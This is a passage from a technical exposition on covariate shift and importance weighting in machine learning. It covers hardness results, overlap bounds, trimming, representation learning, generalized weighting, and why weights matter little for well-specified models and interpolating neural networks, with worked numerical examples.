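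Another construction shows that weighting can make correct predictions wrong. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and the label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.95. Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.85, for a source error of 5%, and so predicts 0 for every target input. Weighted training uses only the source inputs above 0.95 and predicts 1. Under common support, the target labels are also 1, so weighting corrects every prediction. Now suppose the source and target points above 0.95 alternate, as in the previous construction, and the target points have the label 0. A method that matches the samples by intervals would compute the same weights as before, but weighting would now change the prediction for every target input from right to wrong.

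These labels are contrived, since few real labels flip back and forth between neighbouring inputs. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each missing point a tiny source probability would restore common support without changing the phenomenon, because a sample of ordinary size would still miss those points. The essential feature of the constructions is that no rule connects the labels of neighbouring inputs.

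Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the problem remains hard under much stronger assumptions. In their setting, no weight exceeds 2, and the learner knows a very simple class of classifiers that includes a perfect one for the target. (The class has a VC dimension of 1, meaning that it cannot label any two inputs in all four possible ways.) Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, ε the error the developer will accept and δ the accepted probability of failure. As Ben-David (2012) states the result in the slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, no algorithm can succeed on every such problem if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

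√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

examples. For 100 yes/no inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 870 trillion. The square root arises because it is roughly the sample size at which the same input starts to appear in both samples.

Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which samples not much larger than this are enough. Most of the examples can then be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labels needed depends only on the complexity of the class, as in ordinary learning. If the known class instead contains a perfect classifier for the source, the learner doesn't need target inputs. A classifier's target error is at most the maximum weight times its source error, so with weights up to 2, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%.

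All these theorems concern the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* instead starts from a probability distribution over possible problems and measures how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has both samples. It proves that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's risk.

### Overlap with many inputs

Recording more inputs makes it more plausible that p(y|x) stays fixed, as in the employment example, where education had to be among the inputs. But each new input can also make source and target easier to tell apart. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) examined this conflict for treatment effects in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They assume strict overlap, which keeps every propensity score between η and 1 − η, and show that this bound on individual scores also limits how much the treated and untreated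 groups can differ as a whole.

Covariate shift requires only an upper bound on the weights, and their argument then takes a simple form. Suppose w(x) never exceeds W. Let μ_S and μ_T be the vectors of input means, and let a be a vector of length 1. By the importance-weighting identity,

a · (μ_T − μ_S) = E_S[(w(x) − 1) · a · (x − μ_S)].

Subtracting 1 from the weight changes nothing, because a · (x − μ_S) averages zero over the source. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, so

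|a · (μ_T − μ_S)| ≤ √E_S[(w(x) − 1)²] · √Var_S(a · x).

The first average is the variance of the weights, E_S[w(x)²] − 1. Since w(x)² is at most W · w(x) and the weights average 1, it is at most W − 1. The variance of the source inputs along any direction is at most λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. Choosing a to point from μ_S to μ_T gives

‖μ_T − μ_S‖ ≤ √(W − 1) · √λ_max.

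With W = 10 and 10,000 independent inputs of variance 1, the right-hand side is 3. The average shift per input is therefore at most 3 divided by the square root of the number of inputs, or 0.03 standard deviations. With 100 inputs, the limit is 0.3 standard deviations. If each of the 10,000 inputs shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the shift vector has length 10 and the maximum weight must be at least 101.

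Correlation between the inputs raises the limit. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, λ_max is about 1,001 and the average shift can reach 0.95 standard deviations, but only if all the inputs move together. A shift in age that affects thousands of medical measurements might be an example.

D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap also prevents any classifier from telling the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. If the developer has only the upper bound W and pools equal numbers of source and target inputs, the limit is 1 − 1/(2W), because the source density is at least 1/W times the target density at every target input. For W = 10, accuracy is at most 95%. A developer can use this limit as a test. Accuracy of 99% on held-out inputs shows that the maximum weight is at least 50, but common support may still hold because the weights may be finite.

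The difference between two-sided and one-sided bounds matters for normal distributions. Two of them can satisfy strict overlap only if they are identical, as D'Amour and colleagues note, because otherwise the density ratio approaches zero or infinity far from the centre. Covariate shift allows ratios near zero. If the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5,

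w(x) = 2 · exp(−1.5x²),

which never exceeds 2. But this allowance also shrinks as inputs accumulate. With 10,000 independent inputs and a target standard deviation of 0.99 for each, the maximum weight is about e^100.

The number of inputs matters less if the source and target distributions differ in only a few of them. If w(x) depends on only three inputs, the weights need to be bounded only over those three, however many others the developer records.

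### Trimming and overlap weights

One response is to exclude the part of the target that the source does not cover. Richard Crump and colleagues studied this kind of trimming for treatment effects in 2009, and their rule of thumb keeps only people with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. With equal numbers of source and target examples, this range corresponds to weights between 1/9 and 9. Under covariate shift, the developer needs to trim only where the weights are large.

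After trimming, the error estimate applies only to the target inputs that remain. In the photograph example, the estimated error is 8% for the daytime scenes, which make up three quarters of the target. This estimate is useful if the developer can send the night scenes to a person, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on them.

Overlap weights, which Fan Li, Kari Lock Morgan and Alan Zaslavsky proposed in 2018, avoid a sharp cut-off by weighting each example by its probability of belonging to the other group. With samples of equal size, a source example's weight is

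1 − e(x) = w(x) / (1 + w(x)),

which never exceeds 1. It is half the relative density ratio at α = 0.5, so the estimate again applies to a different population from the target.

Trimming can also remove nearly all of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of the pooled data with scores between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate at separating source from target, divided by η. If a classifier is 99% accurate, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the data can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. They therefore suggest looking for ways to modify the inputs instead of the sample.

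### Extrapolation and worst-case bounds

A developer who wants an answer for the whole target has to assume something about the labels in the uncovered part, such as smoothness. If the average label changes by at most 0.02 per unit of x, then five units beyond the last source input it is within 0.1 of its value at that input. This bound depends on the figure of 0.02, which source data cannot verify outside the region they cover.

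Smoothness also allows nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives each target input the label of the closest source input. Ben-David's slides give a guarantee for this method when labels rarely change between nearby inputs. The source must give every region at least a fixed fraction of its target probability, though the two samples need not contain the same inputs. The guarantee therefore covers gaps between source samples, but not target regions where the source has zero probability. The term in the error bound that depends on the number of source examples, m, shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)) for d input variables. With ten variables, halving this term takes 2,048 times as many source examples.

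A parametric model can extrapolate further, but it relies on a stronger assumption. If the true function is a straight line, source data from any interval determine it everywhere, and the developer may not need weights. But a good linear fit to the source data is weak evidence that the true function is linear. Between 0 and 1, the functions x and sin(x) differ by less than 0.16 and may be hard to tell apart with noisy labels, but at x = 3 they differ by 2.86.

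Worst-case bounds avoid such assumptions by allowing any loss in the uncovered region. If the loss is at most M, the interval for the target risk has a width of M times the uncovered share, which gives a range of 6% to 31% in the photograph example. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) extends this to regions where the source density is positive but below a threshold. In those regions, source examples get a weight of 1, and the bound adds M times the amount by which the target probability exceeds the source probability. A higher threshold reduces the variance of the weights but loosens the bound.

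Bounds this wide can still be enough to choose between models. Suppose a second classifier errs on 12% of daytime photographs, so its weighted error is 9%, three points higher than the first classifier's. The developer can run both on unlabelled night scenes. If they disagree on 10% of these, their night error rates differ by at most 10 points, or 2.5 points over the whole target. This is less than the three-point gap, so the first classifier is better overall, although its error rate could still lie anywhere in a 25-point range.

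### Representations with more overlap

Source and target may have common support in a summary r(x) even if they do not have it in the raw inputs x. This is enough if the label depends on x only through r(x). Developers rarely know such a summary, so many methods try to learn one. They train a representation φ(x) and a classifier on top of it to minimize the source risk plus a penalty on the distance between the source and target distributions of φ(x).

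Johansson and colleagues object that the representation can discard what predicts the label. In their example, inputs lie in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive. The source covers the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target covers the other two. Each coordinate has the same distribution in the source and the target. Each also predicts the source labels perfectly, because the two coordinates always have opposite signs there. The training objective is therefore zero whichever coordinate the representation keeps. A classifier that uses the second coordinate also labels every target input correctly, but one that uses the first labels them all incorrectly.

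The failure occurs because covariate shift can hold for x but not for φ(x), just as leaving education out of the inputs made p(y|x) differ between the two states in the employment example. Johansson and colleagues' bound on the target risk has three parts: the weighted source risk in the representation, a term for the remaining lack of support, and a term for the information φ loses. Nobody can estimate the last term without target labels. That term is zero if φ is invertible, but an invertible map cannot create common support where there was none.

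They also argue that a distance between distributions is the wrong penalty, because it can be large under common support and small without it. Suppose the source contains all ten digits and the target only some of them. Common support holds, but to make the two distributions of φ(x) equal, φ would have to map images of the digits missing from the target to the same representations as images of other digits. In their examples, training on source labels alone often did better than methods that enforce this equality.

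Even so, learned representations can work where weighting cannot. A standard benchmark trains on plain handwritten digits and tests on digits laid over colour photographs, so the target images have zero probability under the source distribution. Johansson and colleagues report that, in earlier work, accuracy was over 55% when training on the source alone, over 80% with methods that also used unlabelled target images, and over 95% when training on labelled target images. A representation common to both datasets evidently exists, although an algorithm cannot verify this without target labels.

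### More cautious predictions

Robust methods make less confident predictions for target inputs about which the source contains little information. Anqi Liu and Brian Ziebart proposed one for classification in 2014. It minimizes the log loss under the least favourable target labels consistent with certain averages from the source. The resulting classifier multiplies its log odds by p_S(x)/p_T(x), the inverse of the importance weight. A score that gives a probability of 88% where the weight is 1 gives 62% where the weight is 4, and 50% where the source has no inputs.

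The price is a cautious classifier even where extrapolation would have worked. Double weighting, which José Segovia-Martín and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows a compromise. It gives source examples a weight β(x) and target inputs a weight α(x) between 0 and 1, such that

β(x) · p_S(x) = α(x) · p_T(x).

Setting α(x) to 1 everywhere gives importance weighting, and setting β(x) to 1 gives Liu and Ziebart's method. A developer can choose a method between these two by capping β(x) at, say, 10. An input with an importance weight of 40 then has an α(x) of 0.25, so the classifier's log odds are multiplied by 0.25. Where the source has no inputs, α(x) is zero and the classifier gives every label the same probability.

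### Generalized importance weighting

Labelled examples from the target can supply the missing information directly. Fang and colleagues distinguish four cases: source and target have the same support, the source's is wider, the target's is wider, or the two partly overlap. Ordinary weighting has the correct objective in the first two. For the others, they split the target risk into a covered and an uncovered part:

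target risk = α · E_S[w_in(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)] + (1 − α) · E_out[ℓ(f(x), y)].

Here α is the covered share of the target, w_in is the density ratio between the covered part of the target and the source, and E_out is the average over the uncovered part. The weights may depend on the label as well as the input, so the method does not assume covariate shift, but it does need a small labelled validation set from the target.

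1. Train a network briefly on the source data and use it to extract features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that a dataset occupies, to the source features.
3. Use it to divide the validation examples into covered and uncovered ones, and estimate α as the covered share.
4. Train the network on the weighted source examples and the uncovered validation examples together, using the covered validation examples to estimate the weights.

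In the photograph example, the developer would collect some labelled target photographs and add those taken at night to the training set, giving them a quarter of the total weight.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on image tasks with deliberate gaps in the source. In the parity tasks, the network has to tell odd digits from even ones. The validation sets contained two images per target digit in the digit tasks and ten per class in the object task. The table gives target accuracy in percent. CCSA, an existing method, also trains on the target labels and encourages similar features for images of the same class.

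| Source → target | Validation set only | Source, then validation set | Ordinary weighting | CCSA | Generalized weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: digits 0–3 → 0–9 | 78.9 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Parity: digits 0–3 → 2–9 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Digits: red → red, green and blue | 31.2 | 80.4 | 39.5 | 80.1 | 93.9 |
| Objects: 2 of 5 classes in each of 20 groups → all 5 | 28.6 | 42.8 | 55.8 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

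The large gains over ordinary weighting are partly due to a difference in training data, since ordinary weighting uses the validation labels only to estimate weights and never trains on the uncovered examples. Generalized weighting beats CCSA by 13.7 points on coloured digits and by about 1 to 2 points on parity, but CCSA is about 1 point better on objects. Generalized weighting kept its accuracy better when Fang and colleagues also corrupted some source labels or made some classes rare.

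The gaps in these tasks were also easy to detect, because whole digits, colours or object classes were missing, and the one-class support vector machine separated covered from uncovered examples cleanly. To test the effect of errors in this split, Fang and colleagues randomly reassigned examples in the first parity task, with 20% of the source labels corrupted. Treating 70% of the uncovered examples as covered reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 86.8%, while the opposite mistake reduced it only to 93.6%. It is therefore safer to treat an example as uncovered when in doubt.

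Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the validation set must come from exactly the target distribution and cannot be very small. Their method also uses the uncovered examples for both training and validation, so the model may overfit them and appear more accurate in the uncovered region than it is.

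## Whether a model needs reweighting at all

Weights take effort to estimate, raise the variance, and cannot fill gaps in the source data. A developer could instead train on the source data as they are. Whether that is safe depends largely on whether the model class contains the true relation between inputs and labels. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* proved that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is well specified.

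### A straight line through a cubic curve

Shimodaira's example has a single input. Huang and colleagues, who reused it, give the source inputs a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. In both populations the label is

y = −x + x³ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The model is a straight line, so it is misspecified.

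The slope of the best line under squared loss is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. For a normally distributed input, this equals the average slope of the curve (a result known as Stein's lemma). The curve has slope −1 + 3x², so the best line has slope

−1 + 3 · E[x²] = −1 + 3 · (mean² + variance).

The slope is −1 + 3 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 for the source and −1 + 3 × (0 + 0.09) = −0.73 for the target, so weighting reverses its sign. The curve falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises elsewhere. About 95% of target inputs lie on the falling stretch, but only 55% of source inputs do.

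With unlimited data, the unweighted fit is the line −0.25 + 0.5x and the weighted fit is −0.73x. Their squared errors in the target, excluding noise, are 0.203 and 0.004. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 0.052, about a quarter of the unweighted line's. More source data would only bring that line's slope closer to 0.5. Weighting also adds only moderate variance in this example, since no weight exceeds 3.7 and the effective sample size is 42% of the actual one.

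### The same data with a cubic model

If the developer fits a cubic polynomial instead, the model class contains the true curve, which has the lowest expected squared loss at every input. The true curve therefore has the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs, and the weighted and unweighted fits both converge to it.

In *Lecture 3*, slides for a short course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) give the general argument for the log loss. At any input x, a candidate's expected loss exceeds that of the true p(y|x) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative. They also require the source risk to curve upwards around the true parameters. If every source input were 0.5, for example, infinitely many cubics would fit equally well, and the developer could not tell which was right elsewhere.

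Weighting the cubic model changes only its variance. In large samples, the expected target error above the noise is about 0.35/n without weights and 0.60/n with them. The figures for 1,000 source examples are as follows.

| Model | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Cubic | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |

Weights make the straight line usable, but a better model class doesn't need them, and its error is less than a tenth of the weighted line's.

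Many real models are only slightly wrong. If the curve were −x + 0.1x³, the best slopes would be −0.85 for the source and −0.97 for the target. The unweighted line would have a permanent extra error of about 0.002, while the weighted line would have an extra variance of about 0.16/n. These are equal at roughly 80 examples. With 40 examples the unweighted line is better, and with 400 the weighted line has less than half the excess error of the unweighted line. Shimodaira describes moderate samples as lying between the two extremes and selects the weights with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss.

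### Maximum likelihood on source data alone

Maximum likelihood fits a model by minimizing the unweighted log loss on the source examples. Shimodaira's proof applied to large samples and compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of it. This left open whether another method could do better by using the target inputs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) answered this question for a broad range of parametric models in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*.

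Their result uses the Fisher information, the average matrix of second derivatives of the log loss at the true parameters. Let I_S be this average over the source and I_T the average over the target. With enough examples, the excess target risk of maximum likelihood is at most of order

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

times a logarithmic factor. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the estimated parameters are, and I_T describes how much a given error in them costs in the target. Without any shift the two matrices cancel, and the trace is simply the number of parameters, d.

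Ge and colleagues also prove that no estimator can beat this order by more than a constant factor for every true parameter value in a small region. The lower bound holds for each particular pair of source and target distributions, so it covers estimators that know both p_S(x) and p_T(x) exactly. Even unlimited unlabelled target data would therefore bring at most a constant-factor improvement. The result rules out a faster rate, but the constant in their proof is 1/50, so improvements large enough to matter in practice remain possible.

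Unlike most guarantees for weighting, this one doesn't require bounded weights. In linear regression with d inputs that are independent and standard normal in the source, the trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d, where α is the vector of target means and σ is the target standard deviation of each input. In the earlier example, 100 inputs each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, which raises the trace from 100 to 9 + 100 = 109 and the excess error of unweighted regression by 9%. A weighted fit would have an effective sample of only 12 out of 100,000.

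The number of examples required can be large. For logistic regression with a mean shift of length r, it grows as d⁴(1 + r⁶). Ignoring constants, that is 20,000 examples for d = 10 inputs and r = 1. For phase retrieval, where the label is the square of a linear function plus noise, it grows as d⁸(1 + r⁸), or 200 million examples for the same d and r. Ge and colleagues say the figure for logistic regression may not be tight, because it comes from a general proof. The requirement is certainly loose for least squares. With normal source inputs and noise of variance 1, the expected excess squared error is exactly the trace divided by n − d − 1, so the formula is accurate once n is several times d.

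### The price of weighting a correct model

A model with one parameter shows how much the weights can cost. Let the input be standard normal in the source and normal with mean μ and variance 1 in the target, and let y = βx plus noise of variance 1. The model is a line through the origin, so it is well-specified. An estimated slope b has an excess target error of

(b − β)² · E_T[x²] = (b − β)² · (1 + μ²).

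Without weights, the variance of b in large samples is 1/(n · E_S[x²]) = 1/n, so the expected excess error is (1 + μ²)/n.

With weights, b is Σ w(x_i) x_i y_i / Σ w(x_i) x_i², and its variance in large samples is

E_S[w(x)² · x²] / (n · E_S[w(x) · x²]²).

By the importance-weighting identity, the average in the denominator is E_T[x²] = 1 + μ². For the numerator, w(x) is exp(μx − μ²/2), and multiplying its square by the source density gives exp(μ²) times a normal density with mean 2μ and variance 1. The numerator is therefore exp(μ²) · (1 + 4μ²). Combining the pieces gives an expected excess error of

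exp(μ²) · (1 + 4μ²) / (1 + μ²), divided by n.

| Shift μ | Unweighted factor | Weighted factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.05 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 186 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 30,000 | 3,000 |

At μ = 1, the developer would need 3.4 times as many labelled examples to make up for using the weights. The weighted figures for larger shifts depend mostly on the rare, extreme inputs discussed earlier, so the typical error in a sample of ordinary size is smaller than those figures. But the expected error of the weighted fit can't fall below that of the unweighted fit at any sample size, because ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of all linear unbiased estimators when the noise has the same variance everywhere (the Gauss–Markov theorem).

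If the noise varies with x, the best weights are inversely proportional to its variance, and they still have nothing to do with p_T(x).

Ge and colleagues prove that, for misspecified models, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer when the weighted version converges to the right one. They bound the excess risk of weighted maximum likelihood by a similar expression divided by n, but they must assume that the weights are bounded. Shimodaira's example meets that condition, but the normal shift above doesn't. Their optimality result for weighting is also narrower than the one for unweighted training, because the matching lower bound holds only for specially chosen distributions and model classes.

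### Nearest neighbours and the transfer exponent

A parametric model uses every source example to estimate the same few parameters, so examples far from the target still help. A nonparametric method, such as nearest neighbours, learns mostly from examples close to the input being predicted. For both kinds of model, the main results favour unweighted training when the true function is in the assumed class, even though nonparametric methods might seem more vulnerable to a shift.

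Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure a shift by how much source data lies near a typical target input. Let P_S(x, r) and P_T(x, r) be the source and target probabilities of a ball of radius r around x, with distances scaled so that r is at most 1. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which

P_S(x, r) ≥ C · r^γ · P_T(x, r)

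holds for essentially every target input x and every r, with some positive constant C.

| Source and target | γ |
|---|---|
| No weight exceeds some bound | 0 |
| Target uniform from −1 to 1, source density proportional to x² | 2 |
| Source fills a cube, target lies on a plane through it | 1 |
| Some target inputs have no source inputs near them | Infinite |

In the second row, the density ratio is unbounded at x = 0. In the third, it doesn't exist because the plane has zero probability under the source. Common support fails there, but the source still contains points arbitrarily close to the plane, and a classifier can use them if p(y|x) is smooth. The exponent also depends on which distribution is the source and which is the target. A classifier can learn about the plane from the cube, but not the reverse.

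A rough calculation shows how γ slows learning. Suppose the target is spread evenly over d dimensions and p(y|x) changes at most in proportion to distance. Averaging the labels within a radius r gives a bias of order r. The ball contains at least about n · r^(d+γ) source examples, so the random error is of order 1/√(n · r^(d+γ)). Balancing the two gives a total error of order

n^(−1/(2 + d + γ)).

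The shift therefore increases the data needed as much as γ additional input variables would. With d = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data at γ = 0 and 64 times as much at γ = 2.

Kpotufe and Martinet obtain nearly optimal rates with an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on the pooled source and target examples, without weights. Their lower bounds apply even to a learner who knows p_S(x) and p_T(x), so no weighting scheme could improve the rate. They also point out that the usual bounds for weighting depend mainly on how hard it is to estimate w(x), which can be much harder than the classification problem. Some shifts are hard for any method. For example, two normal distributions that are far enough apart have an infinite transfer exponent, which suggests that weighting's failure there isn't due to a flaw in weighting.

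The exponent has to hold for essentially every target input, so a small, badly covered region can determine it. In 2022, Reese Pathak, Cong Ma and Martin Wainwright proposed a finer measure that averages 1/P_S(x, r) over the target inputs, so that a region with little source data counts in proportion to how often target inputs fall in it. They applied the measure to regression with smooth functions.

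### Kernel regression

The same three researchers studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a function f from a kernel's function space by minimizing the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖f‖² on its roughness. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true regression function h* belongs to that space and that no weight exceeds B. With high probability, the unweighted fit then has a squared error in the target of at most

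4λB · ‖h*‖² + 80σ²B · (log n / n) · Σ μ_j / (μ_j + λB).

Here σ² measures the size of the noise, and the μ_j are the kernel's eigenvalues, which fall quickly if the function space contains only very smooth functions. The first term is the bias from the penalty, and the second is the variance. Raising λ increases the bias and reduces the variance.

If μ_j falls as 1/j², the best penalty λ is proportional to B^(−1/3) · n^(−2/3), and the bound is then proportional to (B/n)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. A source sample of n examples therefore gives about the same bound as n/B examples without a shift. With B = 8, the best λ is half as large as without a shift, and the bound is four times as large. Ma and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method has a better guarantee over all shifts with the same B. To set λ, the developer needs to know B but not the individual weights.

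This comparison is for the worst case, so weights may still help with a particular shift. It also depends on how the penalty is tuned. Cross-validation on source data looks for the best penalty for the source, which by the same formula would be about twice the best penalty for the target when B = 8. In 2023, Kaizheng Wang proposed a way to choose the penalty for the target instead. One part of the source data is used to train candidates with different penalties, and another part to train a model that supplies provisional labels for the target inputs. The developer then picks the candidate that best fits these labels. Ge and colleagues report that, for bounded weights, the method keeps its optimality guarantee even when the size of the shift is unknown.

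Unweighted training isn't always safe for a well-specified kernel model either. Instead of penalizing roughness, developers commonly set a hard limit on it and pick the best-fitting function with ‖f‖ no greater than ‖h*‖. This is also optimal without a shift, but Ma and colleagues construct shifts for which it is not, even though the true function satisfies the limit. The limited fit is the closest admissible function when distance is measured under the source distribution, and it can be very far from the closest one under the target distribution. The tuned ridge estimate avoids this problem by allowing functions considerably rougher than h*.

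When the weights are unbounded but their average square is at most V², Ma and colleagues truncate the weights and prove that the resulting estimator is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For a kernel with only D nonzero eigenvalues, such as the one behind polynomial regression, the estimator's error is of order V²D/n. The earlier bound by Cortes and colleagues gives √(V²D/n). With V² = 3.25, as in the two-group example, D = 10 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.003 and 0.06, ignoring constants. In *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023), Feng, He and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to many other losses, including those for quantile regression and classification, and find rates that match the optimal ones for squared loss.

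### Flexible models that miss the true function

All these nonparametric results assume a well-specified model. Gogolashvili and colleagues drop that assumption for kernel ridge regression. Even a large function space can lack the true function, for example if the space contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. The best approximation is then the projection, the function in the space with the smallest average squared distance from h*. That average depends on the input distribution, so the source and the target generally have different projections.

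They prove that the unweighted fit converges to the source projection and the importance-weighted fit to the target projection. More generally, each choice of weights leads to its own projection. This extends Shimodaira's result from straight lines and other parametric models to kernel methods. It is also consistent with the findings of Ma and colleagues, because every projection equals h* when h* is in the space.

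The distinction may matter less for the most flexible kernels. The functions in a Gaussian kernel's space can come arbitrarily close to any square-integrable function, so there may be no single best approximation at which the unweighted fit stops improving. If no weight exceeds B, a model's target error above the noise is at most B times its source error above the noise, as with the classifiers discussed earlier. So if an unweighted model's source error above the noise goes to zero, its target error above the noise does too. The same bound limits how much weighting can help. If a model's source error is 0.001 above the noise and B is 10, its target error is at most 0.01 above the noise, and even perfect weights could remove no more than that. With B = 1,000, the limit is 1. Developers seldom know the noise level precisely enough to use this as a test, but it indicates when a nearly well-specified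 model is good enough.

### Does covariate shift do much harm?

Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant, because large modern models can represent almost any relation between inputs and labels. But a shift can reduce accuracy even when weighting would not restore it, so their argument does not show that covariate shift is rarely harmful.

Under covariate shift, a model loses accuracy when it has to predict more often where its estimate of the true pattern is poor. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025), which studies kernel regression, gives the usual explanation that patterns learned in training may no longer apply. This is not strictly correct, because the true pattern stays the same under covariate shift. In the one-parameter example, the unweighted slope is the best available, but its excess error at μ = 2 is five times as large as in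 the source.

The two-group example shows the same thing when the model fits a separate average for each group. Weights have no effect on this model, because everyone in a group has the same weight. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the source sample contains 800 young and 200 old people. The estimated averages have variances of 1/800 and 1/200, so the expected excess error in the target is 0.2/800 + 0.8/200 = 0.00425. It would be 0.002 with a sample of the same size from the target, so the shift more than doubles the excess error even though the model is well-specified and consistent.

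Even a model with enough capacity can behave like a misspecified one, because developers restrain large models with penalties and early stopping. Suppose the earlier one-parameter model has β = 1, μ = 2 and a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 on the squared slope. With unlimited data, the unweighted slope is 1/(1 + λ) = 0.91 and the weighted slope is 5/(5 + λ) = 0.98, with excess target errors of 0.041 and 0.002. The model class contains the true line, but the penalty keeps the fit away from it, and weighting reduces the resulting target error just as it does for a misspecified model.

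In this case, though, the developer could get the same slope of 0.98 without weights or their extra variance by cutting the penalty from 0.1 to 0.02. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the gains from kernel mean matching largely disappeared once Gretton and colleagues had tuned their classifiers. Cutting the penalty works less well in a model with many parameters, because a single smaller penalty relaxes the constraint in every direction and adds more variance, whereas weights relax it most in the directions in which target inputs vary more than source inputs.

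In simulations by Kato and colleagues, weighting helped the straight-line model but not the well-specified one, which fits this account. The more recent theoretical results, Lee and Ma's 2025 bounds and Liu and colleagues' 2026 rates, cover only well-specified models, so they don't test the claim where it is weakest.

A developer who suspects that a model is too simple for the target can fit it with and without weights and compare the predictions on target inputs. If the model is well specified, the predictions should differ only by chance. A large difference suggests misspecification, although extreme weights can also cause one in a small sample. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is well specified, because both fits rely on the same few labels wherever source data are thin. In the two-group model, the two fits agree exactly, and the only way to lower the error is to collect more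 data, especially on old people.

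## Importance weights in neural networks that fit their training data

A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and importance weights determine where. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it does not have to accept errors on some examples to avoid them on others. If such a network is trained long enough, the weights lose most of their effect. A well-specified model needs no weights because it converges to the true relation, but a network can fit every training label and still be wrong on inputs it has not seen.

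### Why the weights fade

Classifiers usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is another name for the log loss. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of a score f(x) be the prediction. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−y · f(x))), which is close to exp(−y · f(x)) once an example is clearly on the right side. It never reaches zero, so even after the model has classified every example correctly, gradient descent can keep reducing the loss by making all the scores larger. A weight w changes an example's loss to

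w · exp(−y · f(x)) = exp(−(y · f(x) − log w)).

Weighting is equivalent to subtracting the constant log w from y · f(x), and this constant matters less as the scores grow.

Suppose there are two training examples, a positive one at x = 1 with a weight of 4 and a negative one at x = −1 with a weight of 0.25. The model is f(x) = ax + b, and a and b both start at zero. For the exponential loss and very small steps, the scores after training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) are

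f(1) = log(1 + 8t) and f(−1) = −log(1 + t/2).

The threshold between the two predictions is the point where f(x) is zero.

| Training time t | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = −1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | −0.4 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 6.7 | −3.9 | −0.26 |
| 10,000 | 11.3 | −8.5 | −0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.9 | −13.1 | −0.10 |

Without weights, the threshold would stay at 0. The weights first push it far towards the negative example. The scores then keep growing while the gap between their sizes settles at log 16, or about 2.8, so the threshold drifts back to the midpoint. The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent drives a linear classifier towards this boundary whenever some linear boundary separates the classes.

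When a neural network fits its training data, its decision boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the extra copies do not change which points are nearest to the boundary.

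### Cats, dogs and class weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, were the first to show in realistic networks that the effect of importance weights can fade during training. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small colour photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The ratio of the two class weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256, and training ran for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs varied strongly with the weights, but by the end there was no clear relation between the two.

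They also checked whether networks trained with different importance weights gave the same answers on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, they took the majority vote of nine networks with different random seeds. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on the label of a test image, whereas 78% of networks with the same weighting but different seeds agreed. If such extreme weights had a large lasting effect, the first figure would have been much lower. The two figures don't show that the weighting matters less than the seed, because a majority vote removes much of the randomness of single networks.

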